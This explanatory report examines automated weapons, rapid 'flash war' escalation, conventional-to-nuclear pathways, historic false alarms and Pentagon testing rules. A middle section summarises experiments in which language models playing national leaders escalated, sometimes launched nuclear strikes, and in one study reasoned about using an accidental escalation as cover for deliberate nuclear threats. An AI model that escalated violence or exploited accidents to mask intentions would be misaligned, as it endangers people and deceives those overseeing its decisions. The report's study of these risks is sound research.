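Real exchanges would soon depart from the formula. After 20 minutes of 30-second rounds, the formula gives an incident two million times the size of the original, but both sides would have run out of weapons long before then. Gains would also change during an exchange, for example if a side that had lost only drones then lost a crewed ship.

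### RAND's wargame

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report by the American research institute RAND, describes a wargame with AI and autonomous systems. The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, in which one side acted deliberately but did not foresee the effect on the other. Players also put their systems on different autonomous settings to signal resolve and commitment. This is worrying because a setting chosen to impress the enemy may also determine how quickly a weapon fires and whether anyone can stop it.

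RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially those meant to calm a crisis. A captain who sees an enemy ship turn away may recognise the turn as a signal, while software that tracks threats might record only a new heading. In the model, one side would have lowered its gain without the other noticing.

The wargame makes the mechanism more believable but can't show how often it would occur. RAND describes the work as exploratory and recommends playing more scenarios. The outcome also depended on how the designers thought autonomous weapons would behave, and any designer has to guess at much of that.

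### Language models in simulated crises

Other researchers have had language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make decisions for simulated governments. These experiments test whether the models tend to answer force with more force. They reveal little about the effects of speed, because the governments take turns and nothing happens while a model chooses its move.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the early experiments of this kind. In each simulation, eight fictional countries, all played by copies of the same model, interacted for 14 simulated days. Each day they chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, an early version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to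 follow instructions or avoid harm. Each model played ten times from each of three starting points (a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack), for a total of 150 simulations.

The researchers scored every action, from minus 2 for de-escalation to 28 for violence and 60 for nuclear use. All five models escalated at the start, and none showed a statistically significant decline in escalation over the 14 days. GPT-3.5's score rose the most. Its average in the neutral scenario went from about 10 to 26, or roughly 7% a day. That is much slower than the 44% a round in the feedback model with gains of 1.2, and some of the rise may have come from the countries' own ambitions instead of their reactions to each other. Scores also sometimes jumped by more than 50% in a single turn, and the researchers could not easily predict these jumps.

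Nuclear attacks were rare in most of the simulations. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched one. In the neutral scenario, nuclear attacks made up about 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions, or 1.2 attacks per simulation on average, and about 7% of GPT-4-Base's actions. GPT-4-Base wrote "We have it! Let's use it" to justify one attack, after noting that many countries have nuclear weapons.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models date from 2023 or earlier. Rivera and colleagues called their work a proof of concept and warned that the wording of the instructions probably affected the results. They also gave some countries conflicting goals, so even the neutral scenario contained reasons for rivalry.

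Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tested whether users without technical training could reduce a language model's escalation. They repeated the neutral scenario with a small model, Mistral-7B, and ran each version ten times. With ordinary settings, the average escalation score was 6.37. Lowering the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, from 1 to 0.01 reduced the score by 48%. An instruction to think privately about ways to de-escalate before acting reduced it by 57%, while a 50-word summary of research on escalation reduced it by only 8%.

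The ordinary version used nuclear weapons an average of 0.08 times per country per run, or about six times over the ten runs. With the de-escalation instruction, it never used them. Scores still rose over the 14 days in every version, but they ended about 40% lower with either of the two best measures than without them.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results weaken the idea that escalation is a fixed trait of these models. But they tested only one model and did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a commander might find the calmer version useless and remove the instruction that made it calmer. A setting that can make a model calmer can probably also make it more aggressive, and a government can adjust only its own model.

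*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a harsher scenario. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides judged the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They chose their actions at the same time, from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

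At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. After one side took an action at the nuclear level, which included threats and alerts, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against the other models without a deadline, but won six of eight with one. It also escalated much further in the games with a deadline. Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the rest of the scenarios, but the change suggests that a model that seems restrained in one test may not be in another.

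The games also included accidents. Each action at the nuclear level had a 5 to 15% chance of turning into an action one to three steps higher on the escalation ladder. The side responsible learned that this was an accident, but its opponent saw only the action. This rule caused two of the three instances in which a model reached all-out nuclear war. In one case, GPT-5.2 had chosen nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets". Models also planned to exploit their own accidents. One reasoned that an unintended escalation could provide cover for deliberate nuclear threats.

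Accidents occurred in 86% of the games, largely because the rules set a 10% chance of an accident for each nuclear-level action. At that rate, ten such actions would produce at least one accident about 65% of the time. The models' behavior after an accident is more informative, because a rival that hides or exploits an accident makes the next explanation harder for the other side to believe.

The game's design may have encouraged the escalation. Its rules gave territory to whichever side took the more escalatory action, in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a large enough lead won the game outright. A model that played to win therefore had good reason to escalate. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics on every finding. He also expected newer models to replace the three soon, and they have.

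No people played the same games for comparison, but *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, compared language models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and highly sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario.

Press coverage made Payne's findings sound more general than they are. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) repeats that the models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time". At least one side used a nuclear weapon in 95% of games, but the models chose to use one in a much smaller share of individual decisions. The commentary's main argument is that the fear of AI launching nuclear weapons distracts from more realistic threats. That seems a fair reading of these experiments,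 since Payne points out that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions.

### Reasons to doubt a flash war

Computers can decide in milliseconds, but ships, aircraft and drones take much longer to arrive. Suppose two forces are 100 kilometres apart and attack each other with drones that fly at 180 kilometres an hour. Each flight takes 33 minutes. If people need an hour to decide on each attack, a round in which each side attacks once lasts about three hours. If software decides in a second, the round still lasts more than an hour, which is long enough for a phone call between capitals. At a distance of one kilometre, each flight takes 20 seconds, and replacing the people with software would cut the round from about two hours to 42 seconds. Automation therefore shortens a round greatly only when the weapons are already close to their targets or move very fast.

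Political leaders also control the largest steps. Software on a patrol boat may be able to return fire, but it can't mobilise an army or attack another country's capital unless somebody has connected it to the forces needed to do so. A skirmish could therefore grow without any leader's approval, but it probably couldn't become a war between states that way. This is a good reason to doubt the most dramatic version of a flash war, in which machines take two countries from peace to full-scale war by themselves.

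A more plausible danger is a short clash between automated forces, followed by a crisis that human leaders must handle. Leaders would learn of the first shots only after machines had been destroyed and perhaps people killed, and neither side could easily explain what had happened. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law warns that time pressure could also lead commanders to defer to a machine's judgement.

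Commanders may also have less control over their own forces than leaders assume. CNA's *Summary Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics* warns that uncrewed systems can increase coordination errors within a single military. Remote operators may be far from the region and know less about the orders that apply there, and autonomous systems may need new ways to interpret a commander's intent. A government trying to calm a crisis could therefore unintentionally signal escalation through its own drones.

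The pressure on leaders to act at once depends partly on what they would lose by waiting. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that AI's effect on stability between nuclear powers depends fundamentally on second-strike capabilities, meaning the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A country that is sure it could retaliate has less reason to automate its response. The same reasoning applies less strongly to conventional forces. Commanders have a strong motive to automate a fleet's response if it could lose most of its ships in the first ten minutes, but they can wait if the fleet is spread out and well protected.

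The experiments with language models don't settle whether automated forces would escalate by reacting to each other. The models had no radars, missiles or chain of command, and their actions took effect without delay, so the experiments are better evidence about advisers than about weapons. If a staff officer asked such a model for options and it tended to suggest escalation, it could make each side respond more strongly in a slow, human exchange. The radar and the diving drones in the strait could set each other off with simple rules and no language model.

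There is also no flash war on record, but this is only slightly reassuring because few crises so far have involved highly automated forces on both sides. Even 30 such crises without a flash war would show, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about one in ten leads to one. In Ukraine both armies use drones with AI guidance, but they were at war before these drones appeared, so the fighting can't show whether automation would have started the war. A brief exchange between machines might also go unnoticed among thousands of daily attacks.

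### Where speed matters most

The risk of automated forces escalating by reacting to each other is clearest at close range, where weapons arrive so quickly that people have almost no chance to intervene. Drone boats shadowing each other in a strait, or aircraft and drones over a disputed island, may be able to hit each other within seconds. Close encounters are also common in peacetime, when an exchange of fire would be a far greater shock than during a war.

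The rules for such encounters assume that people are on board. Breaking Defense (2024) reported on a tabletop wargame about American and Chinese uncrewed craft, run by the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution. Tom Shugart, who convened it, considers the current air and sea rules inadequate, ambiguous or inapplicable to such craft. The participating experts concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety protocols even if China refused to, or agreed and then ignored them. The feedback model partly supports this, since one side's restraint can bring the product of the gains below 1 unless the other side's gain is too high. The side that shows restraint may also lose some of its drones as a result.

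A missile defence crew may have three minutes to respond to a low-flying cruise missile, and ballistic missiles approach much faster, so there are good reasons to let software fire interceptors. An interceptor that destroys a missile doesn't attack the other side's territory, so it should cause little escalation. The danger comes from mistakes, such as shooting down a crewed aircraft, or from enemy weapons that automatically attack any radar that switches on. People responding to nuclear warnings face similar time pressure, with far more at stake.

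Automated forces could react to each other fastest in cyber operations, because software can respond across the world in a fraction of a second. Yet most automatic cyber defences only block traffic or disconnect a machine. A serious counterattack usually requires access to the enemy's network, which takes people weeks or months to prepare, so a rapid exchange of major attacks seems less likely than the speed of the technology suggests. In simulations by Rivera and colleagues, an initial cyberattack had no consistent effect on escalation. Compared with the neutral scenario, average escalation scores rose for GPT-4 and Llama-2-Chat and fell for GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.0.

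A cyberattack could do more harm by triggering physical weapons. If it cut the link between a fleet of armed drones and its operators, every drone would switch to its fallback behavior at once, and some might go on to attack, even if the hackers had only wanted to disrupt the fleet for an hour. The fleet's commanders would lose contact with the drones and soon afterwards see the enemy shooting at them, with no way to call the drones back.

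## How a conventional accident could lead to nuclear use

No accident with a drone or any other conventional weapon has ever led a government to use a nuclear weapon. For that to happen, several things would have to go wrong in turn:

1. An accident kills people or destroys something on the other side.
2. The other side's leaders read it as an attack.
3. They answer with force.
4. The fighting threatens nuclear weapons, or the sensors and communications that a government needs to detect a nuclear attack and order a reply.
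5. Leaders fear that they must use nuclear weapons now or lose the chance.

There is less evidence for the later steps on the list. Military accidents happen every year, and some have looked like attacks. A few governments have responded to a drone with force, as Israel did in 2018, but most have waited to find out more. Whether the fighting would then reach nuclear forces depends largely on secret war plans, and no conventional accident has ever led to nuclear use.

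### Why multiplying the steps gives false precision

If each of the last four steps has a 10% chance of following the one before, one accident in 10,000 would lead to nuclear use. At 30% per step, it would be about one in 120, and at 3%, about one in 1.2 million. Nobody has the evidence to choose between these percentages, so an estimate could be wrong by a factor of 10,000.

Multiplying the average probabilities of each step would underestimate the risk even if those averages were accurate, because the same tension that makes one step more likely makes the others more likely too. Suppose there are four steps, and nine accidents in ten happen in calm times, when each step has a 5% chance, while one in ten happens in a crisis, when each has a 50% chance. The average is 9.5% per step, and multiplying the four averages gives about one in 12,000. The correct probability that an accident leads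 to nuclear use is about one in 160, and nearly all of that risk comes from accidents during crises.

Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, note that modellers combine records of close calls with expert judgement and call their own results extremely uncertain. Experts can even disagree about what they are estimating. Gough (2025), in *Beyond borders, Below Thresholds*, reports that about 15 specialists at a February 2025 workshop estimated a 23% chance that Ukraine would deliberately damage a Russian ballistic missile or nuclear-capable launch platform by the end of 2026. Ukrainian drones hit nuclear-capable bombers less than four months later. If bombers count as launch platforms, Ukraine had already done this in 2022, when its drones damaged at least two at Engels air base.

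### Inadvertent escalation and entanglement

Conventional fighting can threaten nuclear forces even if nobody intends it to. The American political scientist Barry Posen called the result inadvertent escalation. In *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (1982), he warned that a major conventional war could push leaders towards decisions they did not want to make. In *Inadvertent Escalation* (1992), he argued that this pressure could arise from ordinary land, sea and air operations, without a blunder or any wish for nuclear war.

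One of Posen's main worries was a 1980s US Navy plan to hunt Soviet missile submarines with conventional weapons early in a war. NATO wanted to keep a war conventional for as long as possible, but Posen told Filipoff in *Barry Posen on Risking Escalation and Scrutinizing Plans* that Moscow could have seen the loss of those submarines as the first phase of an attack on its whole nuclear arsenal. The Soviets might then have used a nuclear weapon to warn the Americans off. The Navy also had a reason to send its own submarines north during a crisis, before any war had begun, because submarines are easiest to follow as they leave port. Nobody ever tested the theory, and Posen knows of no thorough search of the Soviet archives that would show how Moscow saw the plan.

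Analysts call conventional and nuclear forces entangled when they share sensors, bases or communications, or when conventional weapons can threaten nuclear ones. American early-warning satellites, for example, can detect a nuclear attack on the United States, but they also help defences in Europe prepare for conventional missiles. In Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment explained that Russia might attack the satellites to get its conventional missiles through, and Washington might think Russia was preparing for nuclear war. *For Better or for Worse* (Acton, 2019) calls these "incidental attacks" because the harm to the nuclear system is a side effect.

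In *Escalation Through Entanglement*, Acton (2018) describes three ways such attacks could lead to escalation. A government might fear losing its nuclear weapons unless it used them. It might mistake an incidental attack for the start of a nuclear one. Or, if it had plans to destroy the enemy's nuclear weapons before their launch, it might act while it still had the sensors to do so. Acton thinks such an American operation against Russia or China would almost certainly fail, but that leaders might be reluctant to give up the option, partly because they might not understand how unlikely it was to succeed.

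American, Russian and Chinese experts disagree about how serious the problem is. Three Russian specialists report in *Entanglement* (Acton, Arbatov and colleagues, 2017) that Russia keeps missile submarines and bombers at the same bases as ordinary ships and aircraft, mostly to save money and simplify administration. A strike on the ordinary ships could therefore sink missile submarines. They also think that losing early-warning satellites might lead Moscow to begin preparing its missiles for launch. Moscow would probably wait for ground radars to confirm an attack, but it could also treat the destruction of those radars as confirmation. The two Chinese contributors think the risks are real and growing but smaller than many foreigners believe, because of Chinese policy choices. Many Chinese experts trust their country's promise never to use nuclear weapons first, and some suspect that American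 warnings about escalation are meant to hold back China's military.

In 2019 the Pentagon acknowledged that attacks on command centres for China's conventional missiles could unintentionally weaken China's control of its nuclear missiles, according to Luxembourg Forum's *Why the Pentagon must think harder about inadvertent escalation*.

### Cheap drones near nuclear sites

Early-warning radars are large, fixed and hard to hide. In May 2024 a Ukrainian drone attack damaged at least one of the two radars at Armavir in southern Russia, the Arms Control Association reported. Another attack targeted a radar near Orsk, about 1,500 kilometres from Ukrainian-held territory, but apparently did no damage. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) saw no direct military benefit to Ukraine in attacking the Orsk radar, which is too far away to support Russian operations in Ukraine. Whatever Ukraine intended, the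 attacks weakened Russia's nuclear warning system. Russia did not appear to have responded by June 2024.

On June 1, 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked Russia's nuclear bombers in Operation Spiderweb. According to Missile Matters' *Did Ukraine Undermine Russia's Strategic Deterrent?*, it launched 117 small FPV drones from lorries hidden near five air bases. One base was in the Amur region, on the Chinese border. CSIS's *Ukraine's Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?* reports that the drones also struck two airborne warning planes. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. Gough put the number at about 15, while analysts at Jane's, a defence intelligence company, confirmed at least 22 destroyed or heavily damaged.

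This attack was deliberate and successful, but it showed how exposed such sites are. *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence*, in Foreign Affairs, points out that Kyiv went ahead even though Moscow had long insisted that a conventional attack on its strategic forces could bring a nuclear response. The threat may even have made the bombers easier to hit. Starchak (2025), in *Ukraine’s Drone Attack on Russia’s Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications*, lists Russian confidence in the threat as one reason the bombers were still parked in the open.

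Starchak concludes that such attacks in a local conventional war will not provoke a nuclear response. Bombers make up only 12 to 13% of the Russian nuclear delivery systems counted under the country's last arms treaty with the United States, so the losses left Russia's ability to retaliate largely intact. Russia had also been using its bombers to fire conventional missiles at Ukraine.

That explains Russia's restraint in 2025 better than it predicts how Russia would respond next time. Gough warns that missile silos and submarines matter far more than bombers to Russia's ability to retaliate, and that Kyiv might wrongly conclude from the muted reaction that it could attack those too. Drones have kept reaching the bombers. Two more Tu-95s at Engels were damaged beyond repair in late August 2026, six weeks after another had lost its tail, according to Antena 3's *De ceva vreme, Ucraina distruge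 „discret” flota de bombardiere strategice ale Rusiei* (2026). In November Ukraine said it had hit three MiG-31s at Savasleyka, according to Cole's *Map Shows Long Range Ukraine Strike That Damaged Five Jets* (2026). Ukraine did not name the weapon it used. Savasleyka is a base for jets that carry the Kinzhal missile, which can have a nuclear or a conventional warhead.

An accident could produce similar damage. If spoofing pushed a long-range drone off its route to a refinery and it hit an early-warning radar, investigators could not tell from the wreckage what the intended target was. Russia knew who had attacked its bombers because Ukraine said so. Starchak asks how a government would identify the attacker if nobody claimed responsibility. This would be even harder if the drone's owner didn't know where it had come down.

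### Whether leaders would fire first

Kroenig and Massa (2021), in *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?*, doubt that any of this would lead to nuclear use. They call "use it or lose it" a false dilemma because a government that fears losing its nuclear weapons can instead negotiate, hit back with conventional weapons, send submarines to sea or move its mobile missiles. If it fires first at a country that can retaliate, it invites the attack it feared.

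Kroenig and Massa also doubt that leaders would have time to fire first. A bomber flying at 1,000 kilometres an hour covers 100 kilometres in six minutes. In that time a government would have to identify the aircraft, reach its leaders, decide and launch. Entanglement might make war less likely, since an enemy trying to destroy every nuclear weapon would have more targets to find. They point out that nuclear powers used or threatened to use dual-purpose weapons during the Cold War, the 1991 Gulf War and the rivalry between India and Pakistan, and nobody chose nuclear escalation.

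These are good reasons to think that a deliberate first strike is the least likely step in the chain. They apply less well to leaders who believe that enemy missiles are already on the way, because the threat of retaliation can't deter someone who thinks a nuclear war has started. Kroenig and Massa accept that putting forces on alert, or letting lower-ranking commanders launch, could plausibly raise the risk of a nuclear accident. The historical record is also limited, because no nuclear power has lost a large part of its arsenal to another's conventional attack.

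### The false alarms of 1979 and 1983

On November 9, 1979, screens at the North American air defence command (NORAD), the Pentagon and the headquarters of America's nuclear bombers and missiles showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command plane, without the president aboard. Officers contacted the radar and satellite stations, which had detected nothing, and within minutes judged the alarm false. The attack on the screens came from training exercise data, usually described as a tape, which had been written to look realistic and had got into the live warning system.

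The Soviet case happened on September 26, 1983, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner and killed 269 people. A satellite system reported one American missile launch, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he knew the system was new and had flaws. Ground radars did not confirm the launches. The satellite had apparently detected sunlight reflected from high clouds, which the system misidentified as the flames of rocket engines.

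In both cases people used information that the alarm left out, which is the best argument for keeping them in the decision. The American case supports it less strongly, because a simple program could have done the same check by withholding the alarm until a second kind of sensor confirmed the attack. Petrov's reasoning about how a war would begin is much harder to automate, but it could have been wrong. An attacker might open with a few missiles aimed at the leadership, and Petrov said later that he had not been certain. Other officers and political leaders also stood between his report and a launch.

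Historians can study these alarms because people judged them correctly, so there is no way to estimate how often people would misjudge them. The crew of the Vincennes misread correct data in a far simpler situation.

A conventional accident could also remove an officer's reasons to doubt an alarm. Suppose a warning system detects every attack but gives a false alarm in one hour out of 10,000, or a little less than once a year. If the chance of a real attack in any given hour is one in a million, only about 1% of alarms are real. If a crisis raises that chance to one in 1,000, about 91% are real, even though the warning system hasn't changed. An officer who has just heard that drones have destroyed a radar would have good grounds to believe an alarm they would have been right to dismiss the week before.

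### India and Pakistan

On March 9, 2022, India accidentally fired an unarmed BrahMos supersonic cruise missile into Pakistan. It flew about 124 kilometres past the border in under four minutes and came down near the town of Mian Channu, damaging property but hurting nobody. India acknowledged the launch two days later and blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance. In August it dismissed three air force officers for not following procedure, which suggests that human error mattered at least as much as any equipment fault.

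Pakistan protested and asked why India had not told it immediately, but did not fire back. Bloomberg reported that Pakistan had prepared a similar missile but held off because something about the launch seemed wrong. Escalation therefore stopped early, when Pakistani officers doubted that a lone missile with no obvious target was an attack. However, tensions were low that month, and no automated system had to choose a response in those four minutes.

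Three years later, in April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and struck sites there on May 7. Over the next few days both sides sent large numbers of drones across the border, the first such exchange between nuclear powers. India said Pakistan had sent 300 to 400 in one night. Pakistan said it had shot down dozens of Indian drones, including Israeli-made Harops, successors to the radar-hunting Harpy. Each government had reason to exaggerate, and outsiders could not check most of the claims.

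On May 10 Indian missiles hit several Pakistani air bases, including Nur Khan, which is near the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. A ceasefire followed the same day, with American involvement. India may have chosen the base for purely conventional reasons, which is the situation that worries Acton. Neither side used a nuclear weapon, which also fits the record that sceptics cite.

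The drones' effect on escalation is hard to judge. They let both governments strike without risking pilots, which may have delayed heavier attacks, but they also tested air defences and targeted radars, which would have made missile strikes easier. A stray missile like the one in 2022 would have been far more dangerous that week, because Pakistani officers would have had the same four minutes to react and much less reason to think it was a mistake.

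### Which of these dangers need AI

Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, argues that using AI in military decisions leaves people less time for judgement and could make false alarms in nuclear warning systems more likely. Leaders might feel they had to approve a response before they understood what was happening. This is plausible, but Garcia offers no measurements. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, whatever software either side uses. If software analysed the signals five minutes sooner, leaders could use that time to question the warning, or they could simply respond sooner.

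Better sensing could also prevent false alarms. Soviet engineers later checked their satellites against one in a different orbit, because a reflection that looks like a missile launch from one angle will rarely look like one from another. Software could compare many more sensors in this way. But nobody has recordings of a real nuclear attack, so developers would have to train the software largely on simulations. The false attack of 1979 was itself a simulation, and software trained on similar material might have assigned a very high probability to its being real.

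Maas and colleagues describe six ways in which AI could raise the risk of nuclear war. Most of them could happen without it.

| Scenario | Path to nuclear use | Does it need AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Machines order launches or plan attacks | A false alarm leads to a launch that nobody stops | No, older automation could do it |
| Leaders decide under more pressure | Faster fighting, or fear of the enemy's AI, leads to a rushed decision | No, but AI could shorten the time |
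| AI fails in a supporting system | A fault in a power grid or intelligence computer disrupts nuclear command | No, any bad software could do it |
| False information spreads | Leaders believe in an attack that did not happen | No, but AI makes convincing fakes cheaper |
| Hackers attack nuclear command systems | An intrusion disables warning or looks like the start of a war | No, but AI could make hackers more capable |
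| Sensors find hidden nuclear forces | A country fears losing its ability to retaliate and acts early | Often, because the search produces too much data for people |

Automated launch gets the most attention, partly because language models have often chosen nuclear strikes in simulated crises. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, Perimeter, during the Cold War. Once someone switched it on, it could launch the country's missiles if it detected signs of a nuclear attack and lost contact with the Kremlin, though a few human operators were still involved. Maas and colleagues found few states seriously interested in automating launch further, and the American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

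AI probably matters most in the search for hidden forces. Missile submarines deter an attack because an enemy can't find them all. Cheap underwater drones that could follow these submarines for weeks would weaken that assurance, even if the drones' owner had no plan to attack. The Chinese chapter of *Entanglement* adds that an underwater drone can threaten both attack submarines and missile submarines, so China might not believe that the United States was following only the attack submarines. A drone that lost contact with its operators could also start following the wrong submarine, and neither navy would know it was a mistake.

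## Design, testing and operating rules that reduce accidents

Many of the causes of these accidents could have been removed or contained beforehand. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado lacked radios and codes, for example, and the watch team on USS Gettysburg did not know that its IFF was broken. Armed forces can address such weaknesses before a weapon enters service, while it is in use, or after something goes wrong. Every safeguard takes time or money or reduces fighting power, and any of them can fail.

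### Testing and evaluation before use

Realistic testing is meant to reveal faults that appear only in wartime conditions. For a drone, this means cutting its radio link, spoofing its position and flying it over roads full of civilian lorries while a separate team tries to fool it. Such tests use up weapons and months that a force at war may not have. A good result may also be weak evidence of how the weapon will perform in real use. In *Machine Failing*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, cites Rebecca Slayton's finding that missile defences need very different software settings for field tests and for real use.

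Independent evaluators guard against bad results being played down by the people who built or bought a weapon and want to field it. They slow the process, and they help only if someone acts on their findings. Operational tests before 2003 had shown that Patriots could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. The Army neither corrected the fault nor covered it in operators' training, and a Patriot then mistook the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile and shot it down.

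Running different software on different drones limits the harm from a shared flaw. If two programs each run half of a fleet of 5,000 drones, a fault in one can make at most 2,500 drones attack wrongly, instead of 5,000. However, either program might contain such a fault, so the average number of mistakes may not fall. The army also has to pay for, test and maintain both. The safeguard fails if the teams writing the two programs make the same mistake, as many of Knight and Leveson's programmers did.

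Under rules that took effect on September 8, 2026, Pentagon departments must reuse existing code by default, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Reuse saves money and lets engineers repair a fault once for everyone, but the fault may reach many more systems before they find it. The same rules require a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions.

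### Whether accidents begin in procurement

Ding argues that the causes of many accidents arise years before anyone uses the weapon. American contractors have typically used the "waterfall" process that Raytheon followed for the Patriot, in which operators try the software only near the end, when even known faults may be too expensive to correct.

One of Ding's four cases is the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which turned suddenly into the path of an oil tanker near the Strait of Malacca on August 21, 2017. Ten sailors died. About an hour earlier, the captain had switched the navigation system to backup mode, which let crew in different parts of the ship take over the steering. They became confused about which station controlled which propeller. The system had touch screens instead of mechanical throttles, so the crew could not feel the throttle settings. American transport safety investigators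 concluded that this design had made the crew's errors more likely.

The Navy had not consulted its own experts on how people use machines. When it surveyed its crews after the collision, they "overwhelmingly" preferred mechanical controls. Operators told investigators that they regularly disabled the touch screen to avoid moving the rudder by accident. But the crew was exhausted and poorly trained on the system, and the captain had grown used to backup mode partly because he did not understand some of the automated functions. Either better software or a rested crew might have prevented the collision.

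Ding's contrasting case is the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, when American forces and their partners flew out more than 120,000 people. Kessel Run, the US Air Force's software team, had built the flight-scheduling program in short cycles with frequent feedback from users. The program began to fail when there were more flights than it could handle. Kessel Run's engineers repaired it within 12 hours, talking with users as they worked. The military planned and directed 2,627 flights during the operation.

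Four cases are fairly good evidence for part of this argument, that procurement contributed to the three sets of accidents (the Vincennes, the Patriots and the McCain), because Ding traces specific faults to specific design decisions. Also, government auditors had finished their interviews about weaknesses in Aegis testing before the Vincennes shot down the airliner, so hindsight did not shape what people told them.

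The cases can't show how much a different process would reduce accidents. Waterfall development was the usual American practice, so most accidents would involve it even if it did not cause them. A fair comparison would include waterfall systems with good records and quickly updated systems that failed. The Kabul mission was a single success that lasted 17 days, and its software scheduled flights rather than choosing targets. Ding acknowledges that all the cases are American and that one mission doesn't prove a system is safe over years. He also doubts that continuous updates suit nuclear command systems.

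Involving operators early has drawbacks. Experienced people have to leave their units to try unfinished software, and they may still not foresee how others will use it. Frequent changes can also make earlier test results obsolete. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, has recommended bringing in testers early, testing in repeated rounds and collecting users' views throughout. The Pentagon accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one.

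### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). They neither ban autonomous weapons nor require a person to approve each attack. Designers must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that the directive leaves undefined. The more specific requirements include:

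- realistic tests against an adversary who adapts, and a search for unexpected behaviour
- attacks that stay within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or wait for further input from the operator
- displays that trained operators can readily understand, with clear ways to switch functions on and off
- new tests after changes to the software, and monitoring for changes in the weapon's surroundings

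Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. They need not review weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attacks while an operator supervises. That exemption would probably cover a Patriot battery in auto-fire mode, so the review would leave out the kind of weapon involved in some of the best-documented accidents. The testing rules would still apply. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need.

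Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only individual targets or a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, are exempt too. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives an example that is hard to classify. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then search for tanks one by one, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that the operator chose.

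The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, so it may not cover a targeting tool such as Maven. Full compliance might therefore have done nothing to correct the outdated entry for the school in Minab.

The Pentagon did not revise the directive in 2025. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered annual reviews and an update within 90 days, by early September. The Pentagon had not released a new version by early December, though it may have completed one.

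Congress might write stricter rules into law. According to Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a Senate committee's draft defence bill would require that operators be able to supervise and stop autonomous weapons, that fail-safes allow manual control, and that records show how the software selected its targets. The House version is less specific. Congress had not passed the bill by mid-November, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called its future uncertain.

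Written rules also work only if people know and follow them. GAO surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, which are separate from the directive and not binding. The sample was small and some projects were at an early stage, but without monitoring, an army might not notice that a classifier had become less accurate.

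### Cuts to the Pentagon's testing office

The Pentagon's independent testing office, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, sets standards for many of the tests that Directive 3000.09 requires. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 people to 46, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). Hegseth said a review had found redundant work that slowed weapons delivery, and the Pentagon expected the cut to save more than $300 million a year.

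Some reports describe a larger cut because they count authorised posts, including vacant ones. Authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, then rose to 45, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes to 173, partly for reasons unrelated to the cuts. In February 2026 the list included only 15 of about 110 programmes on one fast-track route to fielding.

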